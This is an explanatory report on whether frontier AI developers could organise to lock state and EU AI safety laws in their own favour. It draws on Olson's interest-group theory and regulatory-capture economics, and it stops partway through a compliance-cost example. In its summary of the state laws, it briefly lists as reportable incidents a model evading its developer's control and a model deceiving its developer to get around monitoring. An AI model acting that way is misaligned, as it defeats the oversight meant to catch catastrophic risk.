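# Will AI industry coalitions lock safety rules around established companies?

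## The question and the AI safety rules now in place

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Until recently they mostly decided for themselves how to test those models and what to tell the public about the dangers. The European Union began to place duties on them in August 2025, California followed in January 2026, and laws in New York and Illinois start to apply in January 2027. The technology changes within months, so legislators will probably need to revise these laws more than once.

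It is less certain that they will succeed. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1982 that stable societies accumulate organised groups that fight over shares of income and make rules slow to change. If AI companies form such groups, incumbents (firms already established in a market when a government makes or enforces a rule) could profit from today's safety rules and block their revision even after the rules stop being useful. In this report, incumbent lock-in refers to this outcome.

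Critics accuse AI companies of wanting too much regulation and of wanting too little. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, observes that big American laboratories are warning of risk just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, erode their commercial advantage. The timing is weak evidence of self-interest, since a company that honestly feared its own technology would also be warning about it now. JB Pritzker, the governor of Illinois, made the opposite complaint in July 2026, when the Daily Herald reported him saying that many in Washington are "captive to special interests that profit from the industry having no regulation". Both accusations could be true, of different companies or of one company on different bills, but they describe different problems.

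### What the rules ask for

To train a frontier model, a developer runs an enormous body of text, code and images through a network of numerical parameters, called weights, and adjusts them until the model predicts well. Further training makes the model useful. The developer then tests it, often puts it to work inside the company, and sells access to it or publishes the weights. Four sets of rules now apply to this work or soon will:

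- California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, by the dates that the law firm Goodwin (2025) gives.
- New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 19 December 2025 and again in amended form on 27 March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.
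- Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, arrives in what the law firm Wilson Sonsini describes as two waves, with most provisions starting on 1 January 2027 and the framework and audit duties a year later.
- The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025 for new models, became enforceable on 2 August 2026 and will reach older models by 2 August 2027, on the timetable that EUbusiness sets out.

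Each law applies only above a coverage threshold, which is set by computing power, revenue or measured capability. The three states start at 10^26 arithmetic operations in training and reserve most duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a group that includes Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*. The EU's computing thresholds are lower. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, a model usually counts as general-purpose at 10^23 operations, and above 10^25 it may count as a systemic risk and attract extra duties.

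The main requirement in the American laws is that developers publish a safety framework. Under the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must explain how it decides which capabilities are dangerous, assesses its models for them, responds to the results and protects unreleased weights from theft. The danger is "catastrophic risk", meaning a single incident in which a model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must have done so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

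The statute does not require any particular test. The company sets its own thresholds, carries out its own assessments, and publishes a summary of them when it releases the model, including the extent to which outside evaluators took part. But a large developer that violates its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to a state agency. These include a loss of control that injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk (deception that a test was designed to provoke does not count). California gives developers 15 days to report. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* give them 72 hours, and both raise the maximum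 penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. In all three states, the limit drops to 24 hours when an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

Outside audits are the least common of these requirements. Illinois is the first state to require them (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 2028, a large developer there must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, the fee may not depend on the findings, and the auditor sees unredacted documents. But the auditor checks whether the company's internal controls work and whether it complied with the statute, which includes following its own framework, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass.

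Apart from the audits, the three state laws are nearly identical. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes their common template of definitions and thresholds. The firm's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts that New York amended its bill to align with California's law after Hochul objected that the version the legislature first passed would place "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Dougherty (2026) reports that lawmakers want the template to serve as a national standard built by states, and that they estimate the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market. If the template contains a mistake, all three legislatures would have to correct it.

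### Who writes them

Much of what a company has to do under AI safety laws is decided outside the legislature, partly by agencies. New York's law creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can adopt regulations and consider extra reporting requirements. In the EU, the European Commission publishes guidelines on how it interprets the AI Act's key terms. Independent experts also drafted a Code of Practice that companies can voluntarily use to show that they meet their obligations.

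Standards bodies are a second source. In these organisations, experts, many of them employed by the industry concerned, agree on technical standards, which are written specifications for building, testing or managing something. All three state laws require large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards and the industry's consensus on best practice. Whoever settles that consensus therefore has some influence over what counts as compliance, without a further vote in any legislature.

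The major AI developers invented the published safety framework. California's legislators found in SB 53 that these companies had already established such frameworks voluntarily, and that mandatory reporting was necessary because not every developer's disclosures were consistent or sufficient. The law required a practice that the largest firms already followed and left its content largely to them. There is a decent argument for this approach, since few people outside those firms knew enough in 2025 to write anything more specific. It also meant that the incumbents had less to change than later entrants.

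As of December 2026, the United States has no federal law on frontier models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of those eleven bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Three proposals now before Congress are more ambitious. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would also set up a licensing system, requiring official approval before any advanced model is released. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

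In the meantime, the federal government has a voluntary agreement. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight in late September 2026. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized part of it as an instruction to "police yourselves". A White House task force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Two weeks before the signing, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups wrote to the Senate asking that the government, not the companies, set binding standards, and that Congress not trade strong state laws for weak federal ones.

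### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

People who worry about industry influence over these rules often have different concerns. To separate them, suppose a law requires every frontier developer to pass a fixed set of safety tests before releasing a model.

The tests might be so expensive that only the largest companies can afford them. If they cost $50 million a year, a developer with $20 billion in revenue will barely notice the expense, but one with $100 million will probably give up. Stokel-Walker's headline hints at this kind of rule, a strict one that keeps rivals out. It may still be a good rule if the tests catch dangerous models, because that could justify losing some competition.

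The companies might instead lobby until the tests become optional. That would leave a weak rule that shuts nobody out, since newcomers would get the same lighter burden as incumbents. This is Pritzker's complaint. California may be an example. The governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. A California State Assembly committee analysis shows that a July 2025 draft of SB 53 still included annual outside audits, starting in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow. The final law has none. These documents show that the bill was softened but not who softened it, and a legislator could have dropped the audits for reasons unrelated to lobbying.

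Now suppose that the tests were sensible at first, but after five years models have changed so much that passing them proves nothing. The tests burden every developer in proportion to its size, and nobody benefits from them or defends them. They remain law because the legislature is busy with other matters. This is called ossification, which means that a rule stays unrevised after the facts behind it have changed, regardless of who gains.

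Incumbent lock-in requires outdated tests that also favor established companies. In this scenario, the established companies automated the tests years ago, but a newcomer would have to build a testing system from scratch. When an agency proposes to replace the tests, the established companies lobby against the change and the proposal fails.

The phrase "regulatory capture" tends to blur these cases. It means steering a rule or regulator towards the regulated industry's interests and away from the public's, so it covers the weak rule, the locked-in rule, and also the strict rule if incumbents pushed for it at the public's expense. It does not cover plain neglect. The distinction matters because the remedies conflict. The obvious way to fix a weak rule is to add duties, which can make an exclusionary rule worse. A compulsory review date may be enough to fix a rule that everyone has forgotten,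 but if a rule has wealthy defenders, they will defend it again at the review.

It also affects what counts as evidence. When a company spends money to defeat a new safety bill, that is evidence of the weak-rule problem but very little evidence about lock-in. None of the laws above can have reached lock-in yet, so the question calls for a forecast. The EU's duties are sixteen months old, California's are eleven months old, and those of New York and Illinois have not begun.

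### The four links

For the forecast to come true, four things have to happen, and each would leave a trace that an outsider could look for.

1. The companies organise. Firms that compete for the same customers have to pay for political work in common. The sign is a standing body, with its own staff and budget, that takes a single position on a named bill on behalf of several developers.
2. The rules favour them. Every rule costs something, so the mere existence of a burden shows little. The sign is that a new developer spends a larger share of its revenue on compliance than the established ones do, or waits longer for permission to release a model.
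3. The advantage gets into the text of a law or a standard, where it is harder to dislodge than an informal habit. The sign is a clause that a reader can point to. The state laws already contain a mild specimen. A developer satisfies the disclosure duty if it puts the required information in a "system card", the kind of document that large laboratories were already issuing with new models. But anyone can write a system card, so the advantage is slight.
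4. Incumbents block revision. The sign is an official proposal to update the rule, on evidence that the facts have changed, which fails after established companies have lobbied against it. A proposal that dies of neglect doesn't count. California offers an early opportunity to watch, because its Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the law's main definitions.

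The probability that all four links hold is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. The links are not independent. Companies that have already won an advantage have the money and the motive to defend it, so the fourth link is more likely once the other three hold. Even so, the combined probability falls quickly. As an illustration, if each link had a probability of 0.7, the probability of all four would be about 0.24, and at 0.9 each it would be about 0.66.

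## Olson's theory of interest groups and the tests of it

Companies that compete for the same customers will not necessarily pay for lobbying that helps all of them. Economists overlooked this problem for a long time. In *collective action*, a dictionary entry reprinted after his death, Olson (2008) recalls that they often assumed people with a common interest would act on it. Marx's theory of class conflict relied on the same assumption. In his first book, *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Olson explained why the assumption often fails even when every member of a group would gain. In his second, *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), he examined what happens to a country as organised groups accumulate.

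### Why four firms organise more easily than a thousand

Suppose that a change in an AI law would be worth B dollars in total to a group of n equal companies, and that the lobbying campaign needed to win it costs c. Every company in the group gets the benefit, including those that paid nothing. A company that pays for the whole campaign itself spends c and gets back only B/n, so it gains from acting alone only if

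B/n > c

Suppose the campaign's total benefit, B, is $100 million and its cost, c, is $5 million. If four large firms share the benefit, each receives $25 million, so one of them could pay for the whole campaign and still gain $20 million. If 1,000 start-ups share it, each receives $100,000, and a start-up that paid for the campaign would lose $4.9 million. Either group as a whole would gain $95 million after costs, and the groups differ only in their number of members, n. In this example, a company could pay for the campaign alone without losing money only if its group had at most 20 members, the number at which B/n equals c.

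If the start-ups split the bill, each would pay $5,000 for a return of $100,000. But suppose the expected benefit rises in proportion to what the group spends. One start-up's $5,000 then buys a thousandth of the campaign, which is worth $100,000 to the group but only $100 to that start-up. It does better by keeping its money and hoping that the others pay, and the others can reason the same way. This is the free-rider problem. *Explaining the rain* (Heckelman, 2007) uses game theory to describe such a group as being in a prisoners' dilemma, where nobody contributes. A group in which one member's benefit exceeds the whole cost is closer to a game of chicken. Each large firm would prefer that another one paid, because it would then keep $25 million instead of $20 million, but it would rather pay than see the campaign fail.

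Large firms can also bargain. In *How Bright are the Northern Lights*, a short book on Sweden, Olson explains that in an industry of three equal firms, each notices whether the others are contributing and can adjust its own contribution in response. The firms may bargain until they spend the amount that is best for the group. Without a bargain, they would spend too little. With four equal firms, for example, each would stop once an extra dollar of lobbying brought the group less than $4, because its own share would then be less than $1.

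A group's members are rarely equal, and inequality helps the group organise. If a single investor owned a tenth of every one of the 1,000 start-ups, its share of the benefit would be $10 million, and it would have reason to fund the campaign even if nobody else contributed. Olson called this the "exploitation of the great by the small". The political scientist Russell Hardin argued that Olson had put too much weight on group size. Wikisum's *Hardin collective action* summarises his argument that what matters is k, the size of the smallest subgroup that would gain even if nobody outside it paid. Among the equal start-ups k is 51, since 50 of them would only break even. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out that such a subgroup faces a collective action problem of its own. The 51 also cannot punish the other 949 for free riding without giving up the benefit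 themselves. Hardin's correction seems right, and it means that the number of AI companies is a poor guide to which side will organise and that the distribution of the stakes matters more.

Large groups sometimes organise, but they need what Olson called selective incentives, which are rewards or punishments that depend on whether a member contributed. A union may make membership a condition of employment. The Illinois Farm Bureau, in an example that Econlib takes from Olson's first book, sold farmers cheap car insurance and also lobbied for farm subsidies. Farmers joined for the insurance, and the lobbying was a by-product.

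Established groups have better access to selective incentives than newcomers do. Doctors and lawyers organised before skilled workers, who organised before unskilled workers. Olson knew of no major country in which most consumers belonged to an organisation that worked mainly for them. He also observed that people who would profit from entering a cartelised industry almost never have selective incentives. Some potential entrants are companies that have not been founded yet, so they cannot join or fund a trade association.

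Even a small group or one with good selective incentives takes time to organise, because it needs agreement, capable leaders and some luck. Most groups have to wait for a good opportunity. Olson's favourite example was the young Jimmy Hoffa, later a powerful American union leader, who worked in a Michigan warehouse. Hoffa and his friends struck on a hot June day, when a load of strawberries had just arrived that would spoil unless it moved quickly, and the company gave in.

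### How groups accumulate and slow a country down

In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* Olson drew nine implications from this logic. He wrote of distributional coalitions, organised groups that seek a larger share of existing income for their members instead of adding to the total. An encompassing organisation, by contrast, is one whose members make up so much of society that it bears much of the harm its demands cause. Thingfinder's *Distributional coalitions slow down a society's capacity to adopt new technologies* (2014) reproduces the nine as Olson worded them. In brief:

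1. No country will ever organise all its interests evenly enough for them to bargain their way to the best outcome.
2. Stable societies with fixed borders gather more organisations and more collusion as time passes.
3. Small groups have more organising power than their numbers warrant, and although the gap narrows over time it never closes.
4. On balance, special-interest groups lower efficiency and total income, and make politics more divisive.
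5. Encompassing organisations have some reason to make their society richer and to limit the waste that their own demands cause.
6. Distributional coalitions decide more slowly than their individual members would, have crowded agendas, and fix prices more often than quantities.
7. They slow down the adoption of new technology and the movement of resources to better uses, and so they slow growth.
8. Once they are large enough to succeed they keep others out, and try to limit differences of income and values among their members.
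9. As they accumulate, regulation becomes more complex, government does more, and society develops in a different direction.

The second implication is that interest groups accumulate. They form slowly, for the reasons already given, and seldom disappear once formed. Their officers have little reason to shut an organisation that pays their salaries and gives them influence, as Olson wrote in Resources' *Why both the right and the left have failed*, a magazine summary of the book. The number of groups therefore keeps rising until a war, a revolution or an occupation destroys them.

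Coalitions decide slowly because they need agreement from members who want somewhat different things, while a single firm needs only its managers to agree. Each new question also has to wait behind unsettled ones. According to Marginal Revolution's *The Rise and Decline and Rise Again of Mancur Olson*, coalitions prefer to fix prices rather than quantities for a similar reason: a member can see what another charges more easily than how much it sells.

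Groups resist new technology partly because they decide slowly. A new production method changes which bargain is best for the group, so the members have to negotiate again, and they keep to the old terms until they finish. Some members may also delay the change deliberately because they would lose from it. A coalition of AI developers that had agreed on one way of testing models for safety could delay a better one without intending harm, simply because its members had not yet agreed on a replacement.

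Interest groups create barriers to entry more deliberately, because newcomers reduce each member's share of the benefit. If four firms share a benefit of $100 million equally, a fifth firm of equal size cuts each share from $25 million to $20 million. A cartel has a further reason to exclude new sellers, because they can undercut its price. A political coalition may welcome allies until it has enough money and votes to win, but after that each extra member only reduces the others' shares. Unger and Van Waarden (1999), in *Interest Associations and Economic Growth*, include barriers to market entry among the main harms that Olson attributed to associations. George Stigler had already argued in 1971 that industries use government regulation to keep out competitors.

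### How much damage a group will accept

A group's members also belong to the wider society, so they bear some of the harm their lobbying does. Olson worked out how much of that harm they would have to bear before it restrained them.

Let a group earn a share s of national income. A policy gives it a gain of G and costs society as a whole L in lost income. If the loss falls on people in proportion to their income, the group bears sL of it, and its net gain is G − sL. The policy pays for the group as long as

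L < G/s

so the group gains until society's loss reaches 1/s times the amount the group wins. For a group with 1% of national income, 1/s is 100. Suppose it wins $1 billion from a policy that costs the country $60 billion. Its members bear $600 million of the loss and are still $400 million better off.

By the same arithmetic, the group has little incentive to do anything useful for everyone else. If it spends money to make the whole country more productive, it pays the entire cost but gets only a share s of the benefit, so it gains only if the total benefit is more than 1/s times the cost. Olson (1986), in *An Appreciation of the Tests and Criticisms*, puts the required ratio for the 1% group at a hundred to one. He compared such groups to "wrestlers battling over the contents of a china shop", who break more than they carry off.

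If the group instead earned half of national income, its limit would fall to 2. It would refuse the policy that cost the country $60 billion, because its own share of the loss would be $30 billion, for a gain of $1 billion. It would also spend money on national prosperity whenever the return was better than two to one, and when it did take income from others, it would look for the least wasteful way to do so. *How rich countries die* (Greenspun, 2009) gives a smaller-scale example. A union that represents all of a company's workers has to worry about bankrupting the company, whereas one that represents a tenth of them can push for double or triple the market wage without doing so.

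In Olson's theory, an organisation is encompassing if its members hold a large share of the country's income-earning capacity. He rejected some critics' reading that having many members makes an organisation encompassing. An association of every AI company in a country would still be narrow if those companies together earned 1% of national income.

Voters could in principle stop such groups, but a single vote almost never changes an election, so studying tariff schedules or licensing rules is rarely worth a citizen's time. Olson called this rational ignorance. It helps explain why coalitions seldom ask for cash and instead seek tariffs, price supports and, in a phrase from Olson's book on Sweden, "regulations that restrict entry and competition". These measures usually waste more than a cash payment would, since a firm has to keep producing the favoured product to benefit, but the public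 is less likely to recognise them as transfers. A safety rule could disguise a transfer especially well, because it may also improve safety.

### Germany, Japan and Britain

Olson's best-known evidence came from comparing countries after the Second World War. Dictatorship and Allied occupation had destroyed most of the interest groups in Germany and Japan, and both countries then had "economic miracles". Britain, with the longest record of stability and freedom from invasion, grew more slowly than any comparable democracy. Lane and Ersson (1986), in *Political Institutions, Public Policy and Economic Growth*, report that from 1961 to 1970 Japan's economy grew by an average of 10.7% a year and Britain's by 2.8%.

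However, defeat also left Germany and Japan poor and in ruins. Countries that are rebuilding, or copying technology from richer ones, can grow quickly whatever their interest groups do. Lane and Ersson found that among OECD members, which are mostly rich market economies, those with lower incomes in 1957 grew faster over the following decades. Starting income explained less than half of the variation in growth. Olson's theory could explain some of the rest, but this finding doesn't show that it does.

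The economist Peter Murrell tested Olson's theory by comparing industries in Britain and West Germany. If interest groups were holding Britain back, they should have done less harm in new industries, where they had had less time to form. According to Greenspun's second-hand account, Murrell found that Britain did lag less in new industries. This is better evidence than the national averages, because war damage or a general British malaise should have affected old and new industries alike. It isn't conclusive, since Britain's old industries may have had other troubles, such as foreign competitors with lower wages.

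A second kind of historical evidence comes from markets that suddenly grew. In medieval towns, guilds of merchants and craftsmen controlled who could produce what. When a kingdom unified and opened its towns to outside goods, the guilds lost their captive customers and were too small to lobby the new national government. Olson's theory predicts fast economic growth after such a change, until larger groups form. He points to such growth in England, in Germany after its customs union, in Japan after the Meiji restoration of 1867–68 and in the first members of the European Common Market.

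In England, textile merchants carried wool to scattered cottages for spinning and weaving because this was cheaper than production under guild rules, even with the considerable expense of transport and bargaining. Growth also concentrated in suburbs and new towns that had no guilds. This evidence shows producers moving away from the restrictions, which a comparison of growth rates cannot show. But Olson chose the cases himself, and he conceded that the timing of growth does not necessarily establish its cause.

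Olson relied on history partly out of necessity. AAAS (1982), the publisher of the journal *Science*, reported that a numerical proof of his thesis would be difficult because it required an overwhelming amount of information, but other researchers still attempted one.

### Regressions on states and countries

Olson's own statistics came from the American states, which share a currency and a federal government but differ in age. He measured a state's age from its admission to the Union, except in the former Confederacy, where he counted from the end of the Civil War because he thought defeat had destroyed the old institutions. Heckelman reports that older states had more union members and slower income growth, and that states with more union members also had slower income growth.

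The pattern is what Olson expected, but older states differ from younger ones in other ways. Rosser notes in *The rise and decline of Mancur Olson's view* that they also had older industries. The South had peculiarities of transport and society that Olson had trouble fitting into his argument. Union membership is also a rough measure of interest groups, since it leaves out trade associations, professional bodies and everyone else who lobbies.

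In 1988, Virginia Gray and David Lowery tried to improve on this by respecifying Olson's model for the states and measuring interest groups more thoroughly. The effects they found were quite different from those the model predicted. Paul Brace and Youssef Cohen objected that the study exaggerated the importance of the groups' size and omitted crucial outside influences on growth. Gray and Lowery defended their specification in the same exchange, *How much do interest groups influence state economic growth* (Brace, Cohen and colleagues, 1989). The dispute at least shows that the result for the states depends heavily on how researchers measure groups and which other variables they include.

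In the early 1980s, Kwang Choi built an index of "institutional sclerosis" to compare countries. It scored each country mainly on how long its political structure had lasted without a major upheaval. In Choi's regressions, countries with higher scores grew more slowly. Lane and Ersson extended the index to all the OECD countries and added each country's starting income to the equation. Higher scores still predicted slower growth, and the index mattered more than starting income. The result held when they also allowed for the size of the service sector, where productivity tends to rise more slowly.

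Lane and Ersson found less support for Olson's theory when they measured interest groups directly. Once they allowed for a country's income, neither the share of workers in unions nor the centralisation of the unions had much relation to its growth. Olson's theory suggests a U-shaped curve, with the worst results at middling levels of unionisation, where there are many groups and none is encompassing. Lane and Ersson found little sign of this curve except in the 1960s, and then only if they included Spain and Portugal, where authoritarian governments ran the unions.

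Other work gave more support to the idea of encompassing organisations. Olson cites separate studies by Lars Calmfors and John Driffill and by Bradford DeLong and Lars Jonung, which found lower unemployment in countries with either encompassing organisations or decentralised, competitive markets than in countries with a dense network of narrow groups.

Choi's index measures the age of institutions, and Olson's measure for the states is also an age, so neither counts interest groups. Using age as a stand-in assumes that older societies have more groups, which is one of the claims being tested. An old, stable country is also likely to have industrialised and become rich early, and either could slow its later growth. Choi's index even includes a standard measure of when a country modernised. Heckelman notes that only a handful of studies have directly tested whether stable societies accumulate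 groups, while most have tested the supposed effects of accumulation on growth, or the link between stability and growth without examining the groups themselves.

*Special-Interest Groups and Growth* (Wilson, Coates and Heckelman, 2007), a working paper, tests Olson's theory using counts of interest groups in 86 countries at two points in time, for a total of 169 observations. Countries with more groups had slower economic growth. They also had slower capital accumulation and productivity growth, the two ways Olson thought groups harmed economies. The abstract of the published version, reproduced in Lewis (2011), *Costs and Benefits*, presents the counts as a way to reduce the problems of identifying cause and effect in earlier work.

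This is probably the most relevant statistical support for Olson, because it counts interest groups, the subject of his theory. But the count gives a powerful employers' federation the same weight as a weak one, and does not distinguish encompassing organisations from narrow ones. Slow growth might also lead people to organise to defend what they have.

Heckelman's survey, published 25 years after Olson's book, reviewed more than 50 separate works, both regressions and case studies of single countries. It concluded that the evidence supports the theory "generally but certainly not universally". The method, the place of publication and the location of the researchers did not seem to bias the results. However, a good number of the studies relied on age or stability, and counting studies does not correct a flaw that many of them share. On this evidence, interest groups probably slow growth on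 average, but nobody has measured the size of the effect well.

### Where the theory has trouble

The miracle economies eventually slowed. For 1961 to 1983 as a whole, Lane and Ersson put West Germany in the slowest of four groups of OECD countries, with Britain and the United States. Japan remained in the fastest group, but its growth also fell sharply in later decades.

Olson's theory would lead us to expect this slowdown. Occupation had cleared away the old groups but did not prevent new ones from forming, so the advantage would last only until they did. He also thought that encompassing organisations tend to decay as small factions within them gain control of decisions and pursue narrow interests. *The varieties of eurosclerosis* (Olson 1995) discusses the decline in European growth since his 1982 book. The explanation is plausible, but the theory does not specify how long groups take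 to re-form or encompassing organisations take to break down, so it could fit a slowdown after fifteen years or after fifty.

Sweden raises a similar difficulty. It avoided the war, kept its interest groups and still grew well, which Olson explained by saying that its unions and employers' federation were encompassing. France had less destruction than Germany, and there he pointed to the rivalry of communist, socialist and Catholic unions, which stopped any of them from monopolising a workplace. Each explanation may be correct, but Lane and Ersson record the complaint that a defender could always rescue the theory by adding a special hypothesis for the awkward case. In their own tests, they also found that growth varied much more from year to year within countries than it did between them, which can't be explained by institutions that barely change from one year to the next.

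Britain, Olson's main example of decline, also fits his theory poorly. Margaret Thatcher's government (1979 to 1990) broke the power of many interest groups without an invasion or a revolution. Rosser concludes that this undercut the claim that a stable democracy must stagnate. Schofield (2003), in *Power, prosperity and social choice*, likewise judged that the thesis no longer seemed to fit the United States and Britain by the new millennium. Rosser's criticism is right about the tone of Olson's book but slightly unfair to its content. In the 1982 magazine summary, Olson had already proposed peaceful remedies, including freer trade, the repeal of special-interest laws and strict antitrust enforcement, though he doubted that politicians would adopt them until his diagnosis was generally accepted. The British case is encouraging for AI safety rules because it suggests that organised opposition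 to revising them can lose in ordinary politics.

Research on trust also challenged Olson's theory. The political scientist Robert Putnam had argued that clubs and associations teach people to cooperate, which should help an economy. Stephen Knack and Philip Keefer tested both views in *Does Social Capital Have an Economic Payoff?* (1997), using surveys from 29 market economies. Trust between strangers was associated with stronger economic performance, but membership of formal groups was not, contrary to Putnam's argument. Knack and Keefer also did not find the drag on growth that Olson expected from unions, parties and professional associations.

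That result conflicts less with the counts of interest groups than it appears to, because Knack and Keefer measured how many people belonged to groups, while Coates, Heckelman and Wilson counted the groups themselves. A country in which nearly every worker belongs to one large union has high membership and few organisations, and Olson would expect it to do fairly well. The number of members may be the wrong thing to measure, as he argued in his reply to his critics.

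### What carries over to one young industry

Olson's explanation of why small groups organise more readily than large ones is the part of his theory that applies most easily to AI. A few very large developers have a great deal at stake in any law on frontier models, and each could pay for a lobbying campaign out of its own share of the benefit. If he is right, they should organise well before start-ups, and longer still before companies that do not yet exist or the members of the public who would bear the risks. This need not take decades, because they can hire existing lobbyists and trade associations.

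The formula assumes that the companies want the same thing. If a rule would be worth $25 million to each of two firms and would cost each of two others the same amount, B for the four together is zero, and the firms will probably run two opposing campaigns. Whether AI developers share an interest therefore has to be judged separately for each bill.

The 1/s rule is harder to apply to AI safety. If the frontier developers together earned 0.5% of national income, by Olson's calculation they would gain from a rule until it cost the country 200 times their gain, and an association of all of them would hardly be more restrained than an association of half. But the calculation assumes that losses fall on people in proportion to income, and losses from a failure of AI safety may not. If a disaster led the government to halt the training of new models, developers would bear far more than 0.5% of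 the losses and would have a selfish reason to keep the rules effective. If the harm fell mainly on strangers and nobody could trace it to a particular model, developers might bear less than 0.5%. Olson's argument therefore gives more reason to worry about rules against diffuse or untraceable harms than about rules against spectacular accidents.

The evidence on the accumulation of interest groups applies least well to AI safety rules. It covers whole countries over decades and measures growth in national income, which an outdated test for AI models would barely affect. None of the regressions includes data on the text of rules or on who opposed changing them. In the evidence closest to a single industry, Murrell's comparison and the history of the guilds, new industries and new places are associated with fewer restrictions. Olson wrote in 1982 that foreign trade was forcing America either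 to reform old industries like steel or to leave them for fields like high technology, which had fewer special-interest organisations.

Olson's theory gives good grounds to expect that large AI companies will organise, but much weaker grounds for predicting how soon, if ever, they will be able to stop a safety rule from changing. A coalition of half a dozen firms might form within a year, but it would have had only that year to acquire privileges worth defending.

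## How a safety rule can favour established firms

A safety rule gives established companies an advantage only if it burdens their rivals more than it burdens them, or keeps new rivals from appearing. The companies may have planned this, but it can also happen when everyone involved wants only safety, because small firms often find the same duty harder to meet than large ones do. The best-known person accusing AI companies of seeking such an advantage is David Sacks, an investor who used to advise President Trump on AI policy. He usually directs the accusation at Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

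### Why an industry might want regulation

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation because governments can do things for them that they cannot do themselves. A government can keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes (butter producers wanted to suppress margarine), and enforce prices that cartel members would otherwise undercut. It can also subsidize an industry, but a subsidy brings little lasting benefit if the industry is easy to enter, because new firms arrive to share it.

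Stigler tested the idea on the truck weight limits that American states set in the early 1930s. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many trucks, and where railways carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. They also allowed heavier trucks where the roads were stronger. The limits therefore protected roads as well as commercial interests, which makes it hard to infer anyone's motives from the rule alone.

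A firm can even profit from a rule that raises its own costs. Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained how in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983). Suppose a rule adds $1 to a large company's cost of serving each subscriber and $3 to its rivals' cost. If the rivals' higher costs push the market price up by $2, and the large company keeps its subscribers, it earns $1 more on each of them. Roughly, it gains when

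Δp > Δc

where Δp is the rise in the market price and Δc is the rise in its own average cost. It doesn't have to drive anyone out of business, and it doesn't have to lose money first, as it would in a price war. So when an AI company points out that a rule it supports will cost it money, this is not enough to show that the rule is against its interests.

Bruce Yandle's article *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains how such rules win political support. Baptists campaigned on moral grounds for laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Bootleggers, who sold it illegally, benefited because the laws closed their legal competitors for the day. The Baptists were sincere, and they supplied a public argument that the bootleggers could not have made themselves. The two groups did not need to meet.

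The firms in such an alliance often have the most influence over the form a rule takes. Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler's *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981) describes how environmental campaigners and producers of high-sulphur coal from the eastern United States ended up on the same side in the 1970s. The resulting policy pushed new power stations to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if they burned cleaner western coal. The campaigners got less pollution, but western coal lost much of its advantage and electricity users paid more than they needed to. An AI company that sells models and employs many people worried about catastrophe could be both Baptist and bootlegger, perhaps without being sure which motive lies behind its support for a rule.

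### One rule and three firms

Many compliance costs are fixed, meaning a firm pays about the same whatever its sales. Suppose a safety rule costs every covered firm $10 million a year.

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Cost with an exemption below $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| $600 million | 1.67% | 1.67% |
| $100 million | 10% | 0 |

Suppose the rule has no exemption and the smallest firm previously made a profit of $8 million a year. After paying $10 million for compliance, it loses $2 million a year and closes, and its customers move to the other two firms in proportion to their size. The largest firm gains about $98.8 million in revenue. If it keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit, it gains $19.8 million, pays $10 million for compliance and ends up $9.8 million better off. The middle firm gains only $1.2 million in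 revenue and, after paying the same compliance cost, ends up $9.8 million worse off.

The largest firm profits only because a competitor closed. If investors had covered the small firm's losses, as they do for many AI start-ups, the largest firm would have been $10 million poorer.

With the exemption, the smallest firm pays nothing and stays in business. The largest firm pays $10 million and gains no customers, so it has no commercial reason to want this version of the rule unless it expects a worse one. The middle firm is now at the greatest disadvantage, because it pays 83 times as large a share of its revenue as the largest firm does, while the smallest firm pays nothing.

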